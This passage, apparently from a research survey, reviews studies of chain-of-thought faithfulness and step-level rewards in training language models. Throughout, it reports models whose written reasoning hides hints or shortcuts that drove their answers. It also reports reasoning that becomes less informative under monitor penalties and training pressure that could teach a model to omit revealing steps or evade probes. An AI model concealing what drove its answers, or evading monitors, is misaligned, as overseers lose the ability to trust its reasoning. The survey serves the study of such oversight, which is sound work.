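*Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, reports that rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning did not increase that dependence, and that results varied more between repeated runs than between types of reward. One explanation in the paper is that disturbing the reasoning changes a model's answer mainly because it disrupts the expected format. A model can then come to depend on having some text there, whatever the text says. CIR has the same weakness, because cutting off the reasoning removes both its content and its form. The rise in SR makes this explanation less likely for the gains that Yu and colleagues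 found, but a comparison with filler text of the same length would test it directly.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Even when a written step influences the answer, the reasoning can omit something else that influenced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early tests from 2023. Miles Turpin and others put cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and others cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. They found that answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

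In 2025, Yanda Chen and others extended the first kind of test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When one of six kinds of hint changed the answer, the written steps mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Training on outcomes modestly increased how often the steps mentioned hints, but the improvement then levelled off.

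Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged, since three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same responses.

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar gaps in ordinary questions. The researchers asked models, for example, whether one place lies south of another, then asked the question in reverse. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It justified the first answer by comparing hemispheres and the second by claiming that "south of" had no meaning between continents. Systematic contradictions of this kind affected 13.5% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%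 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

The study also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to Putnam competition problems. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive integer solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example with n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the key step is unsupported, so an outcome reward would reward a lucky step. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step to be invalid.

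Models with extended thinking took fewer shortcuts than similar models without it. Arcuschin and colleagues take these shortcuts as evidence that the text conceals how the model found the answer. That is plausible, but a model may have relied on a bad argument while writing even if it can recognise the argument as bad when asked.

Arcuschin and colleagues also searched for errors that a model silently corrects. In one response, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y for a number of bananas, then used the correct y = 2 × 70 two steps later without mentioning the change. Their detector flagged at most about 2% of correct responses on any of the three sets of problems. They report a negative result because the only convincing cases were ones where the model had probably seen the problem in its training data. These cases still matter for step credit, since a model that has memorized an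 answer can reach it whatever steps it writes.

### Which sentences change the answer?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of individual sentences by resampling. They cut a response just before a sentence, had the model continue 100 times and kept the continuations whose first sentence had a different meaning. They compared the answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. They used 20 responses from a 14-billion-parameter model, half of them wrong, with an average length of 144 sentences.

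Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more influence than calculations. Forcing an immediate answer, as CIR does, ranked calculations highest instead. A problem asking how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666 shows why. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. Its 13th sentence then proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

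Resampling can understate a sentence's importance. If a model almost always writes 33 after deciding to count the multiples of 3, few continuations will contain anything else, and the sentence will seem unimportant even though the final sum uses the 33. A related problem is that a model often repeats a deleted idea later in the response. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until the idea stays out of the whole response, and only then measure its effect. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences into decision-making tasks changed behaviour much less than inserting sentences the model itself might have written at that point.

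In the same study, the researchers selected reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the first part of that reasoning to the same model without the hint. The more of it they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had therefore influenced the text without being mentioned in it, which Macar and colleagues call "nudged reasoning". This is hard for a step scorer to catch, because a hint can affect which facts the model recalls and how often it reconsiders, even if each sentence is true.

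### Training on the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics*, by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), tested whether reasoning has to be correct for a model to benefit from it. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the search records between mazes, so the reasoning was unrelated to the problem. A program could check every line of the models' reasoning against the algorithm's rules.

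Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of mazes without loops, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct records and 83.3% for those trained on swapped ones. The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO. The table gives results on the type of maze used in training.

| Type of maze | Search records | Correct paths, before and after GRPO | Valid reasoning among correct paths, before and after |
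|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The third row matters most for step credit. The outcome reward raised accuracy by 33 points, while the share of correct answers with valid reasoning fell by almost half. A reward for valid steps would probably have slowed that fall, but the swapped models show that a model could find the path without valid steps.

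It's less clear why meaningless records help so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, since accuracy fell when only a small share of the records were swapped. The extra tokens may also give the model more opportunities to compute the path internally, regardless of their content. The researchers report largely similar results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes, even though such a model has already learned from human writing, so its words start out with more meaning than the search records had.

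### When the text has to carry the computation

Some tasks are too long for a model to do internally. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Results from the last layers can return to the first layers only through the token the model writes. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on how many simple operations, such as additions, a model can perform in sequence between written tokens. The limit is 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. If a task needs a longer sequence, the model has to put intermediate results into its text.

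Simple arithmetic fits well within these limits, so a model doesn't have to write anything before answering 47. The limits also depend on the model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) reports that a similar measure has grown slowly across open models, but could rise sharply in designs that pass internal states forward instead of words.

Experiments support the idea that harder tasks make models rely more on their text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They compared the probes with another language model that predicted the answer from the written reasoning alone. On MMLU, a test that relies largely on recalled knowledge, the probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the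 two predictions improved at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS, a large open model from OpenAI, the difference between the two tests was smaller. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the predicted answer, so these passages tended to reflect real changes inside the model.

Scott Emmons and others argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning becomes a reliable guide to its behaviour when the task requires reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues qualify this claim in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They took diagnoses that a model gave less than 1% of the time without written reasoning and measured how often it gave them with and without a particular fact about the patient. If a model reaches the right diagnosis 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact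 must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers it gave with the fact.

On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct responses and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model may have needed the text for other parts of the diagnosis and accounted for the patient's sex separately. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to reliably reveal a factor's influence only when handling that factor itself takes many consecutive steps.

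### What happens when training judges the text

An outcome reward does not directly reward the reasoning, whereas a PRM or a judge model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), drawing on experiments by Bowen Baker and others, warns that rewarding the reasoning text can make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions. One way this could happen, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that a reward model may score a plausible explanation higher than a faithful one.

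*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's written reasoning can become less informative about what the model does under pressure to shorten the reasoning or under penalties from a monitoring model. Further training reversed part of this loss by rewarding reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict.

Training without scoring the written steps doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that training image-processing models for accuracy often made their reasoning less faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the reward while models use shortcuts that seldom appear in their reasoning.

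*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a signal from inside the model instead of from the text. A fixed probe detects when a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working, and training uses this signal to filter rewards. This kind of writing fell by 11% to 100% across four subject areas and two model designs. The probe reads the original model, not the one in training, which makes it harder for the model in training to learn to evade it.

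### Credit for steps in a failed response

Yu and colleagues measured the effects of outcome rewards, and Bogdan and colleagues measured the influence of sentences but did not train on that measure. Neither study tested giving credit for correct steps in failed responses, so any claim about how such credit changes the influence of sentences is an inference.

Partial credit is probably best justified on hard problems, where it is also most useful. Models seem to depend more on their written reasoning when a problem is hard for them, and most of their responses to such problems fail. Reinforcing the correct 33 in a failed response should help if later steps use the number. When a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, credit for valid steps may only teach it to write tidier working.

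Training also puts the most direct pressure on the written steps when responses fail. The outcome reward for a right response still favours whatever produced the answer, but when every response in a group fails, VPPO's training signal depends entirely on how a PRM scores the text. The model could learn to reason better, but it could also learn to leave out the steps most likely to contain a visible error, much as responses got shorter when Jung and colleagues penalised every invalid step equally. The experiments on monitoring don't settle how likely this is, because a penalty for revealing unwanted behaviour differs from a penalty for bad arithmetic, since correct arithmetic is often useful to the model.

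Measuring progress would reduce the risk of crediting steps that do nothing. It would also give little credit to a necessary step that the model nearly always writes, but such a step hardly needs reinforcement. A more direct check is to change the 33 in response A to 34 and have the model continue from there. If the total is then one higher than before, the model is using the number. If the total stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have either ignored the number or corrected it.
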